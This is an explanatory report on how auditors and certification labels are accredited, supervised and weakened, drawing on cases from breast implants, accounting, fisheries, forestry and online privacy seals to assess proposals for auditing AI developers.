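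In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. A certifier must show that its auditors, and the people who review their work, understand AI systems and their risks well enough to judge a company's procedures. It must also follow rules for working out how long an audit should take. Those rules make it harder to undercut rivals by doing cursory audits, which is roughly what the low prices in Gujarat suggested some pollution auditors were doing.

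Accreditation is better at keeping out incompetent certifiers than at catching dishonest ones. Auditors know when an assessor is watching, so they have every reason to be thorough that day, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions during laboratory tests. The assessor doesn't normally repeat the audit, so watching it provides much weaker evidence than a back-check.

The accreditor also depends on fees from the certifiers it examines. EU law limits the harm by allowing each country only one national accreditor, which must be non-profit and may not compete with those of other countries. In the United States several accreditors compete, so a certifier can look for a lenient one.

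A certifier can issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without being accredited. A buyer should check that the certificate names an accreditor and that the accreditation covers AI management, because a certifier accredited for quality management may not be accredited for AI.

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

In March 2010, inspectors discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Surgeons had put PIP's implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The implants carried the CE mark, which manufacturers need in order to sell medical devices in the EU.

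To use that mark on implants, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national government designates to assess products under EU law. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV's job was to assess PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to assess the file describing their design. Its job did not include testing the contents of implants from the production line.

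TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived, then showed the auditors records of the approved gel. TÜV did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants. Patients later argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little approved gel to make so many implants.

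Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do, and the court ruled in 2017 that it has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. But if a notified body has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to find out. The court left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body owes patients compensation.

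Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In a 2020 case brought by another patient, it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts disagreed for years. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court quashed that reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent for part of the period in 2021.

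Patients therefore waited more than ten years to learn whether the certifier owed them anything, and the answer depended on the country. Much of the argument was about what TÜV had agreed to examine. An AI auditor that has agreed only to read a developer's documents could defend itself in the same way after an accident.

EU legislators have since closed part of the gap. Notified bodies must now visit makers of the riskier medical devices without warning at least once every five years.

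PIP's invoices also suggest a test for AI auditors, who could compare a frontier developer's declared training runs with its electricity bills and records of chip use. A company can forge one set of records fairly easily, but making several sets agree is much harder when outsiders hold some of them.

Liability gives auditors little extra incentive to be careful about the worst AI risks. A small nonprofit evaluator could never pay for a catastrophe, so fear of a lawsuit would add little to its other reasons for care. Unlimited liability might also drive away the few organisations that can do the work. A sensible rule would make auditors liable for carelessness up to a fixed sum, require them to carry insurance for that sum, and leave the developer responsible for the rest.

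### Inspecting the auditors' work

American accountants have had a much more active supervisor since 2002. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them or revoke their registration. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm can't reduce the board's income by leaving.

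The inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and review the working papers to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The share of inspected audits that failed this test was 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board publishes a report on each firm, and failure rates differ widely between firms. In 2023 the rate was 18% at PwC and 86% at BDO.

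An auditor can gather too little evidence for accounts that happen to be correct, so those rates don't mean that nearly half of all company accounts are wrong. The inspectors also pick many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Small changes in the rate from year to year reveal little because the mix of inspected audits changes too, but a difference as wide as the one between PwC and BDO is more informative.

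Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments had refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but in both cases auditors were less lenient when someone could check them.

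An auditor can cheat its supervisor if it learns which audits will be inspected. Some senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, with help from people who had worked at the board, and revised the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. A supervisor of AI auditors would have to keep its inspection plans secret and limit how soon its staff can take jobs with the firms they inspected.

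The hardest decision for a supervisor is whether to remove an auditor. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm that it called a "sham audit mill". More than 1,500 filings had relied on the firm's work, and its clients had the inconvenience of finding other auditors. Removing one of the largest firms is harder because its clients have few alternatives. After Arthur Andersen was convicted over Enron and collapsed in 2002, large companies had only four firms to choose from. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and did not take it to trial. Many observers thought they were afraid of reducing the four firms to three.

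Only a few organisations can currently audit the most advanced AI models. If everyone knows that the supervisor can't do without any of them, the threat of removal won't deter anybody. Smaller penalties would be more believable. The supervisor could bar individual auditors, stop a firm from taking new clients for a year, or publish its error rate beside those of its rivals.

### The Delve allegations

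Auditors who certify computer security are supervised less strictly than those who audit company accounts. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certificates, of faking compliance. According to the writer, Delve supplied invented evidence, such as records of meetings that never took place, and drafted the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined anything. The writer cited hundreds of leaked draft reports with nearly identical wording.

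Delve denied it, saying that it provides software and templates, and that independent auditors reach their own conclusions and issue the reports. In April the start-up investor Y Combinator, an early backer, parted ways with Delve.

The accusation, the denial and the split with Y Combinator are public, but they don't show how many certificates were false, if any were. Identical wording is suspicious but can be innocent, since companies that use the same software often have the same controls and describe them in the same words. Invented evidence would be far more serious. To find out how many certificates were false, someone would have to check a random sample of the certified companies to see whether the controls in their reports existed.

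No regulator routinely inspects the work behind SOC 2 reports. An accounting firm needs a licence to issue them, and another accounting firm reviews its work every three years, but the firm under review chooses the reviewer. The PCAOB doesn't inspect these reports because they aren't audits of a listed company's accounts. This weakness now matters for AI because companies can combine a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Careful technical testing of the agent would not make up for a SOC 2 report that was signed off carelessly.

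### What six companies agreed at the White House

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. Its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in full:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure that the models don't hack into other systems.
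2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord uses the word "should" for these layers and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although some news reports described the layers as mandatory. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

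A company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because of the word "or", a company could choose an accounting firm that reads policies, or a laboratory that tests models and never looks at a policy.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

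| Matter | What the companies have agreed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Qualifications | An "auditor or evaluator" | Training, experience or accreditation |
| Independence | The outsider is "independent" | Which payments, jobs or past work rule someone out |
| Standard | Minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027 | Whether the six standards will be equally demanding |
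| Reporting | Reports go to a board committee, which will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company sees them |
| Breach | Trump called the accord "morally binding" | Any penalty |

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, which is odd because an auditor needs written requirements to check a company against. An auditor could use the month to learn how the company works. It could also help write the standards, but then it would be judging its own work in February.

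The best-known criticism of the accord, made by Desai, is that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the accord's text supports the criticism. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of completely different quality. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before the work begins and have their own work independently reviewed. The independent review is closest to what the PCAOB does, and would burden Schellman as well as its rivals.

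Accreditation, which Desai also recommends where appropriate, would be a doubtful test of whether a firm can audit frontier models. ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that audit how a company manages AI, and a firm could meet it without knowing how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. Strictly requiring accreditation today might exclude specialist evaluators and admit generalists.

The White House also did not announce any way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as able to deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it is the most obvious agency to pursue a developer that advertises an independent audit it never had.

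The accord still has some value. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. A public date is easier to check than a general promise, and from January journalists will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. But in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find.

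Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. Developers can withdraw from the autumn 2026 pilots whenever they like, but such a law would remove that option.

### Who assesses high-risk AI in Europe

EU law sets the rules for AI systems but leaves much of the checking to developers. Under the AI Act of 2024, a developer must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to show that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Whether an outsider takes part depends on the kind of system.

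| Kind of system | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where the developer has fully applied official European standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometric systems where those standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and migration | The developer |
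| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself one, such as a medical device or a lift | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No conformity assessment; separate duties apply |

So a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can itself declare that the software complies. It can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk if the system does only a narrow preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

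Legislators limited outside assessment at first because they thought that existing certifiers knew a lot about product safety but had little experience with risks such as unfair hiring. The European Commission can later extend it to more of the listed uses. Even when a developer has made its own declaration, national authorities can examine the system after it goes on sale and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The credibility of these declarations will depend on how often the authorities examine systems.

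Under the rule for biometric systems, developers need a notified body while the official standards are unfinished, but once the standards are ready, a developer that follows them can do without one. This will lead to fewer outside checks, on the theory that a clear rule leaves less to judge. Evidence from New York's emissions tests gives that theory some support, since tighter rules left garages less room to be lenient. But the garages were separate businesses from the car owners, whereas a developer without a notified body assesses itself.

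Where the law requires a notified body, the developer generally chooses and pays it, and may choose one in another member state, as PIP did. Certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The main rules were to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late, and the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

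Frontier models fall mostly outside this arrangement. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers could use the second exemption often while evaluators are scarce.

### Licensing private verifiers

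Some American states could take a middle course between voluntary audits and a government inspectorate. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic. The plan has four steps:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
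2. Private bodies apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed body and follows its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of bodies that fall short.

A California bill of 2025, SB 813, would have allowed the state to designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. SB 813 did not become law that year. California instead passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. The state is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

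Supporters of licensing say that private bodies can hire experts at market salaries and change their tests in weeks, while a legislature takes years. Different verifiers could also try different methods, and the state could learn which work. A state agency would need fewer specialists to supervise five verifiers than to examine every model itself.

The main objection is that developers choose their verifier, so what happened with credit ratings could happen again. Licensing sets a minimum standard for verifiers, but a developer can still look for one that barely meets it. Verifiers might likewise apply for a licence in whichever state has the easiest conditions.

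Protecting developers of certified models from lawsuits increases the temptation to arrange a false pass. If an unsound model exposes its developer to $50 million in expected damages, and a certificate would remove that risk, the developer could gain up to $50 million from a false pass. The certifier in the previous section's example expected to lose only $0.9 million by giving one, so the developer could offer a contract that more than covers that loss and still come out ahead.

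A legislature could reduce this problem while keeping legal protection for certified developers. It could make the protection partial, and cancel it if the developer withheld information or the model had changed since the examination. It could make the verifier pay part of the damages after a careless audit. It could also assign verifiers at random to prevent developers from choosing their own, though developers would probably resist that most.

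The state must also be able to carry out the fourth step. Gujarat's regulator had the power to strike off bad auditors but hardly used the reports it received. When accidents are rare and severe, a state can't wait for outcomes to judge verifiers, so it would need to repeat part of their audits. That would require some of the scarce experts whom licensing was supposed to leave to the private sector. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, so state licences might not last.

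### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are instead working on their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and punishes those who break the rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

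*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report from 金融界, gives the fullest description of SAFA. SAFA would turn the developers' voluntary safety promises into specific standards, support outside testing before release and make rules for reporting incidents. It would also set the qualifications for people who audit models and laboratories, which the White House accord left out. The founders hope to start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about running it.

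Developers know more about frontier models than anyone else, and they could agree on a standard long before Congress does. They also have an interest in one another's conduct, because an accident at one company could lead to regulation of them all. The kosher agencies had a similar reason to agree on common standards and shun a careless certifier.

But SAFA would operate without government oversight, which is the strongest restraint on FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted the government involved, and 金融界 adds that they turned to self-regulation after that effort stalled.

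Self-regulation in finance has failed badly even with a government supervisor. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who kept their profit margins artificially wide. Those dealers had a lot of influence in the association. An outside authority eventually discovered the failure and forced reforms, but SAFA would have no outside authority to do this.

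FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and carry on, but SAFA would begin with three, and any of them could cripple it by leaving. The law generally requires stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, whereas an AI developer could leave SAFA if it disliked a ruling. Some developers may never join. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the White House accord, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

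A supervisory body's power to set auditors' qualifications is the one most open to abuse. Its founders could write a rule that excludes their severest critics without naming them, for example by requiring a security clearance that usually only former employees hold. They could also set the entry requirements so low that any consultancy qualifies. A body with a majority of outsiders on its board would be less likely to do either, especially if it had to publish its reasons for each rejection and an independent panel heard appeals.

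Elon Musk has suggested that the leading developers, including several in China, should test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and more reason than anyone to look for them. They would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults and delay a competitor's launch, and every test would give them a close look at a competing product. Their findings would be useful leads for an independent auditor, but a poor basis for deciding whether to certify a model.

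SAFA's founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself, as a centre at the US Commerce Department does now. If it did, it would compete with the evaluators whose qualifications it controls, and a developer could reasonably ask why it should pay for an outside audit as well. It would be simpler for SAFA to write the standard, inspect the auditors' files, and leave the testing to outside evaluators, whose work it would be free to criticise.

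## Keeping a label from losing its meaning

A label can lose its value without anyone committing fraud. The standard's owner may lower the standard or let certifiers interpret it more generously. Rival labels may multiply until readers can't tell a strict one from a lax one. The makers of the worst products may be the most eager to get the label. The pass mark may also stay fixed while products change, until nearly everything passes.

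### Lowering the standard

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which WWF and the food company Unilever founded in 1997, owns the best-known label for sustainable fish. A fishery hires an independent certifier, which scores it out of 100 on indicators covering the fish stock, the wider ecosystem and the fishery's management. The fishery fails if any indicator scores below 60 or if the average for any of the three areas is below 80. It has to improve any indicator that scored between 60 and 80 by a deadline, but can use the label in the meantime. The MSC gets most of its income from royalties on labelled fish, so it earns more when more fisheries pass.

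Froese and Proelss (2012), in *Evaluation and Legal Assessment of Certified Seafood*, concluded that 31% of the MSC-certified stocks with enough data were overfished and still being fished too hard. The MSC's scientists replied that the paper used the wrong definition of "overfished". The paper counted a stock as overfished if it was smaller than the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Fisheries agencies usually reserve the word for stocks below a much lower limit, because even a well-managed stock fluctuates around the target.

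Gutiérrez and colleagues (2012), some of whom worked for the MSC, compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones and found that 74% of the certified stocks were above the target size, against 44% of the others. On those figures, a stock above the target was nearly three times as likely to be certified as one below it. The label was therefore informative about stock size, though about a quarter of the certified stocks were still below the size that the critics considered the minimum.

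Another dispute was about how certifiers apply the standard. Christian and colleagues (2013) reviewed 19 formal objections to MSC certifications and found that only one had stopped a fishery from being certified. They argued that the standard's loose wording let certifiers be too generous. The MSC's scientists answered that objections had often led certifiers to change scores or add conditions. Either a biased process or weak objections could explain why the other 18 failed, so the count doesn't show which side is right.

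AI seals have the same weakness. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own risk criteria, and documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls, so certifiers could become more lenient under either standard without any change to its text. The owner of a standard could detect this by giving certifiers the same old case files every year and checking whether, for example, files that failed in 2026 pass in 2028.

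### Rival labels for wood

Environmental groups including Greenpeace and WWF started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a global forest treaty. A year later the American timber industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. FSC supporters called the SFI a sham, and in 2005 they took out a full-page newspaper advertisement comparing it to a fox guarding a henhouse. By about 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares, while the SFI and other schemes under the same international umbrella had certified 232 million. Fischer and Lyon use this history in *Competing Environmental Labels* to introduce a model of the effects of such rivalry.

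The rivalry seems to have pushed standards in both directions. The SFI at first let companies report on their own compliance, but it introduced outside audits in 1998 and later separated from the trade association. Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, attributes much of this tightening to public comparisons with the FSC, which made the SFI's gaps embarrassing.

The FSC, meanwhile, made its labels easier to qualify for. It originally required a labelled product to consist entirely of certified wood, but it now also has a "Mix" label for products that include some uncertified wood, provided that wood meets basic conditions such as legal harvesting. Competition, a shortage of certified wood, or both may have encouraged the change. Greenpeace left the FSC in 2018, complaining that it didn't protect forests consistently.

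SAFA, the AI developers' planned standards body, would start out much like the SFI. The forest labels suggest that an industry scheme can improve if a stricter rival exists and people keep publishing comparisons of the two.

### How an easy label changes a strict one's effect

In Fischer and Lyon's model, firms can reduce the environmental harm they cause, and some can do it more cheaply than others. Customers pay more for a greener product but can judge it only by its label. An environmental group sets its label's standard to maximize total environmental improvement, while an industry association sets its own to maximize total profit.

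A firm that improves by *s* can charge ln(1 + *s*) extra and pays θ × *s* for the improvement, where θ is its cost per unit of improvement. If there is only one label, the firm joins only if θ is below ln(1 + *s*)/*s*. A stricter standard gets more improvement from each member but attracts fewer members. If θ is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, the results are as follows.

| Labels on offer | Standard | Share of firms | Total improvement per firm in the industry |
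|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's only | 9 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9 (group), 1.53 (industry) | 8.4% and 42.3% | 1.40 |

Competition makes the industry association lower its standard from 2.16 to 1.53. The firms with the lowest costs now prefer the strict label, so the association adjusts its own label to suit firms with higher costs.

Total improvement is the same with both labels as with the strict one alone. Out of 1,000 firms, 156 would join the strict label if it were the only label. When the easy label appears, 72 of them switch to it and do much less, but 351 firms that had no label join it and do a little, which exactly offsets the loss.

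That balance depends on firms' costs being evenly distributed. In simulations with other cost distributions, the easy label tended to do harm when most firms had similar costs, because it attracted firms that would otherwise have met the strict standard. It was more likely to help when a few firms could improve cheaply and most couldn't. Fischer and Lyon suggest that rival labels may therefore be useful when an industry is young, and that merging them may be better later.

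Makers of AI agents range from tiny start-ups to large software companies, so a label that is easier to earn might bring in firms that would otherwise do nothing. The six companies in the White House accord differ less in what they can afford, so an easy label would probably attract developers that could have met a strict one.

The model also adds up improvements, which makes sense for pollution because ten small cuts can equal one big one. Adding them up makes less sense for AI models that could help someone build a weapon, because if ten developers each install a tenth of the necessary safeguards, an attacker can still get help from any of the ten models.

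### When readers can't tell the labels apart

Fischer and Lyon assume that customers know what each label requires, while Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, assume that they don't. A shopper who sees an unfamiliar label on a product can conclude either that the product is good or that the label is easy to get. If the product has a bad reputation, the shopper will lean towards the second conclusion. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him.

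Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so shoppers with no information expect 0.5. If they know how demanding the label is, they expect a product that passes to have a quality of 0.75, averaged over all possible standards. If they have no idea how demanding it is, they expect only 0.67.

Adding more labels makes this worse. A shopper who can't rank the labels learns only that the product met the easiest label's standard. The expected quality of a labelled product falls to 0.58 with four labels and 0.54 with ten, and returns to 0.5 with very many, even if every certifier is honest. Firms may still pay for certification, because shoppers would assume the worst about a product with no label.

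The reputation of the companies that use a label also affects its credibility. A disreputable company gains by adopting a label that respected companies use, but its presence makes the label less convincing when they use it. The respected companies may then leave, which removes the best evidence that the label was strict. An AI certifier should therefore care which clients it takes first, since buyers may judge the standard by the companies that meet it.

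A company choosing an AI agent may now come across ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1, UL 3115 and SOC 2, which cover different things. Harbaugh and colleagues think their model fits ordinary shoppers better than professional buyers, who have good reason to find out what a label means. A bank's security team can read all four standards, but a dental practice buying an appointment-booking agent probably won't.

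One remedy is to make a single label the expected one, so that readers can learn something from its absence. Harbaugh and colleagues show that readers can learn more this way even when the expected label isn't the toughest. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, has a joint offering with AIUC that could make AIUC-1 the expected label for agents. That would reduce confusion, but it would also make the standard's gaps harder to correct, because a better rival would start out unknown.

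### When the worst products want the seal most

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites from the late 1990s, and Microsoft and eBay displayed them. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than uncertified ones.

Edelman had to find out which sites were untrustworthy when neither users nor TRUSTe knew. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site's sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular websites with TRUSTe's list of members in January 2006.

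Based on its tests, SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 uncertified sites (2.5%). Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be rated untrustworthy. One certified site, which offered "free" gifts, led to 485 emails a week.

In these data, a trustworthy site was about 45% as likely to carry the seal as an untrustworthy one. Someone who was 80% confident in a site should have lowered that to about 64% on seeing the seal.

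Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as sending hundreds of emails, so a site could fail the tests while keeping every promise it had made to TRUSTe. But most visitors would have taken the seal to mean that the site was safe to use, and the tests were a reasonable check of that. Complicated sites might be more likely both to seek certification and to fail automated tests, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and those with the seal still failed more often than those without it.

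In response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with the study's result. Some bad sites may have improved to get certified and still been worse than average, and a certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still accept sites it should have rejected.

Bad sites had more to gain from TRUSTe's seal than famous shops, which visitors already trusted. A site that planned to sell its visitors' addresses needed something to reassure them, and the seal was easy to get because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in about ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required any member to change anything. In its own terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely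 on its certifications.

None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the 2006 tests, while 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had no tests from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had not changed. If that assumption is roughly right, the respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that made it valuable to the less trustworthy sites that joined later.

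A rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data (1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. Being strict did not make BBBOnLine popular. It had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants.

The Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly re-examinations it had promised, and that it let clients describe it as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit company. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. It had charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal. The case was based on what TRUSTe had said about its own checks, so a certifier that describes its checks precisely gives regulators specific claims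 to hold it to.

AI start-ups have the same reason to want a seal as unknown websites did. Elfenbein and colleagues found that a quality badge on eBay's British site helped sellers with short track records the most. Newcomers include both honest firms and dishonest ones that haven't been caught, and only a real examination can tell them apart. An unsafe company can get a seal based on documents more easily than one based on tests, because it can write a good policy almost as easily as a safe company can.

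### When nearly everything passes

Suppose a certification test initially passes 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones, so a sound system is nine times as likely to pass as an unsound one. The test then stays the same for three years, and developers learn what it contains. If 99% of sound systems and 90% of unsound ones now pass, a sound system is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, and the seal is almost no evidence that a system is sound.

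A high pass rate can also mean that every product has really become safe, in which case the seal is accurate but no longer helps anyone choose between them. The certifier needs to know whether the products have really become safe, and the best way to find out is to use tests that developers have never seen.

The owner of a label can plan for products to improve, as the EU does with its energy labels. By 2017, more than 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold in the EU were rated A+, A++ or A+++. In 2021 the EU began returning appliances to a scale from A to G, leaving the top class almost empty at first. EU law now requires a review when 30% of the products sold reach class A, or half reach A or B. The American Energy Star programme generally considers a stricter standard when about half of the products on the market qualify.

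A rule like this takes some pressure off the standard's owner. Without one, the owner has to tell paying clients that it has decided to make their certificates harder to keep. AI seals could have a similar rule, such as replacing a set of attacks once 80% of applicants resist all of them.

### What happened when eBay raised the bar

In September 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge. The new badge required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 in sales over a year, with very few low ratings or disputes with buyers. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

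*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) studied the effects in about 400 product categories, from digital cameras to beads. The same rule removed under 10% of badges in some categories and as many as half in others, so the researchers could compare heavily and lightly affected categories. They measured a seller's quality as the share of all its transactions that ended in positive feedback, which is more revealing than the public score, typically 100%.

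Raising the threshold for a badge can raise the average quality of both badged and unbadged sellers, even if no seller changes. If ten sellers have quality from 1 to 10 and those at 7 or above get a badge, the badged sellers average 8.5 and the others 3.5. If the threshold rises to 9, the badged sellers average 9.5. The others now include sellers 7 and 8, so their average rises to 4.5.

On eBay, sellers who kept their badge got higher prices, as did sellers who had never had one, while those who lost it got relatively lower prices. Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and won it back within three months clearly improved their service.

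New sellers also entered the more affected categories in greater numbers, though this effect faded after about six months. Their average quality rose and stayed higher. Hui and colleagues roughly estimate that buyers were 2% better off. The new badge also came with lower fees and a better position in search results, which may explain some of the effects, although the results held up when the researchers tried to allow for these benefits.

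The model also predicts that a stricter badge attracts more very bad sellers, because they now share the unbadged group with decent ones. The 2019 version of the study found clear evidence of better entrants at the top of the quality range, while the estimates for the bottom matched the prediction but could have been due to chance. Hui told the American Economic Association, in *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), that a platform such as Uber might benefit from a lower standard, since passengers need an acceptable driver more than an outstanding one.

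This matters for AI because the worst products may do most of the harm. A demanding voluntary seal rewards the best products, but it may also make people less alarmed when a product has no seal. It would work better alongside a compulsory minimum standard that keeps the most dangerous products off the market.

### Europe's ban on unverified green labels

Two studies for the European Commission suggested that many green claims and labels were unreliable. One examined 150 environmental claims in 2020 and found that 53% were vague, misleading or unfounded, and that 40% had no evidence behind them. The other examined 232 environmental labels and found that almost half had weak verification or none. Packaging Gateway reports that campaign groups have since said over half of green claims are misleading. If they took that figure from the 2020 study, they overstated its result, because the 53% includes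 vague claims, which may not mislead anyone.

Since 27 September 2026, companies in the EU may show consumers a sustainability label only if a public authority created it or it is based on a certification scheme. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) requires someone independent of both the company and the scheme's owner to monitor compliance. According to the certifier Bureau Veritas, the scheme must be open to all companies that can meet its terms, and its owner must consult experts and have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists Fairtrade, B Corp and the FSC among the labels covered.

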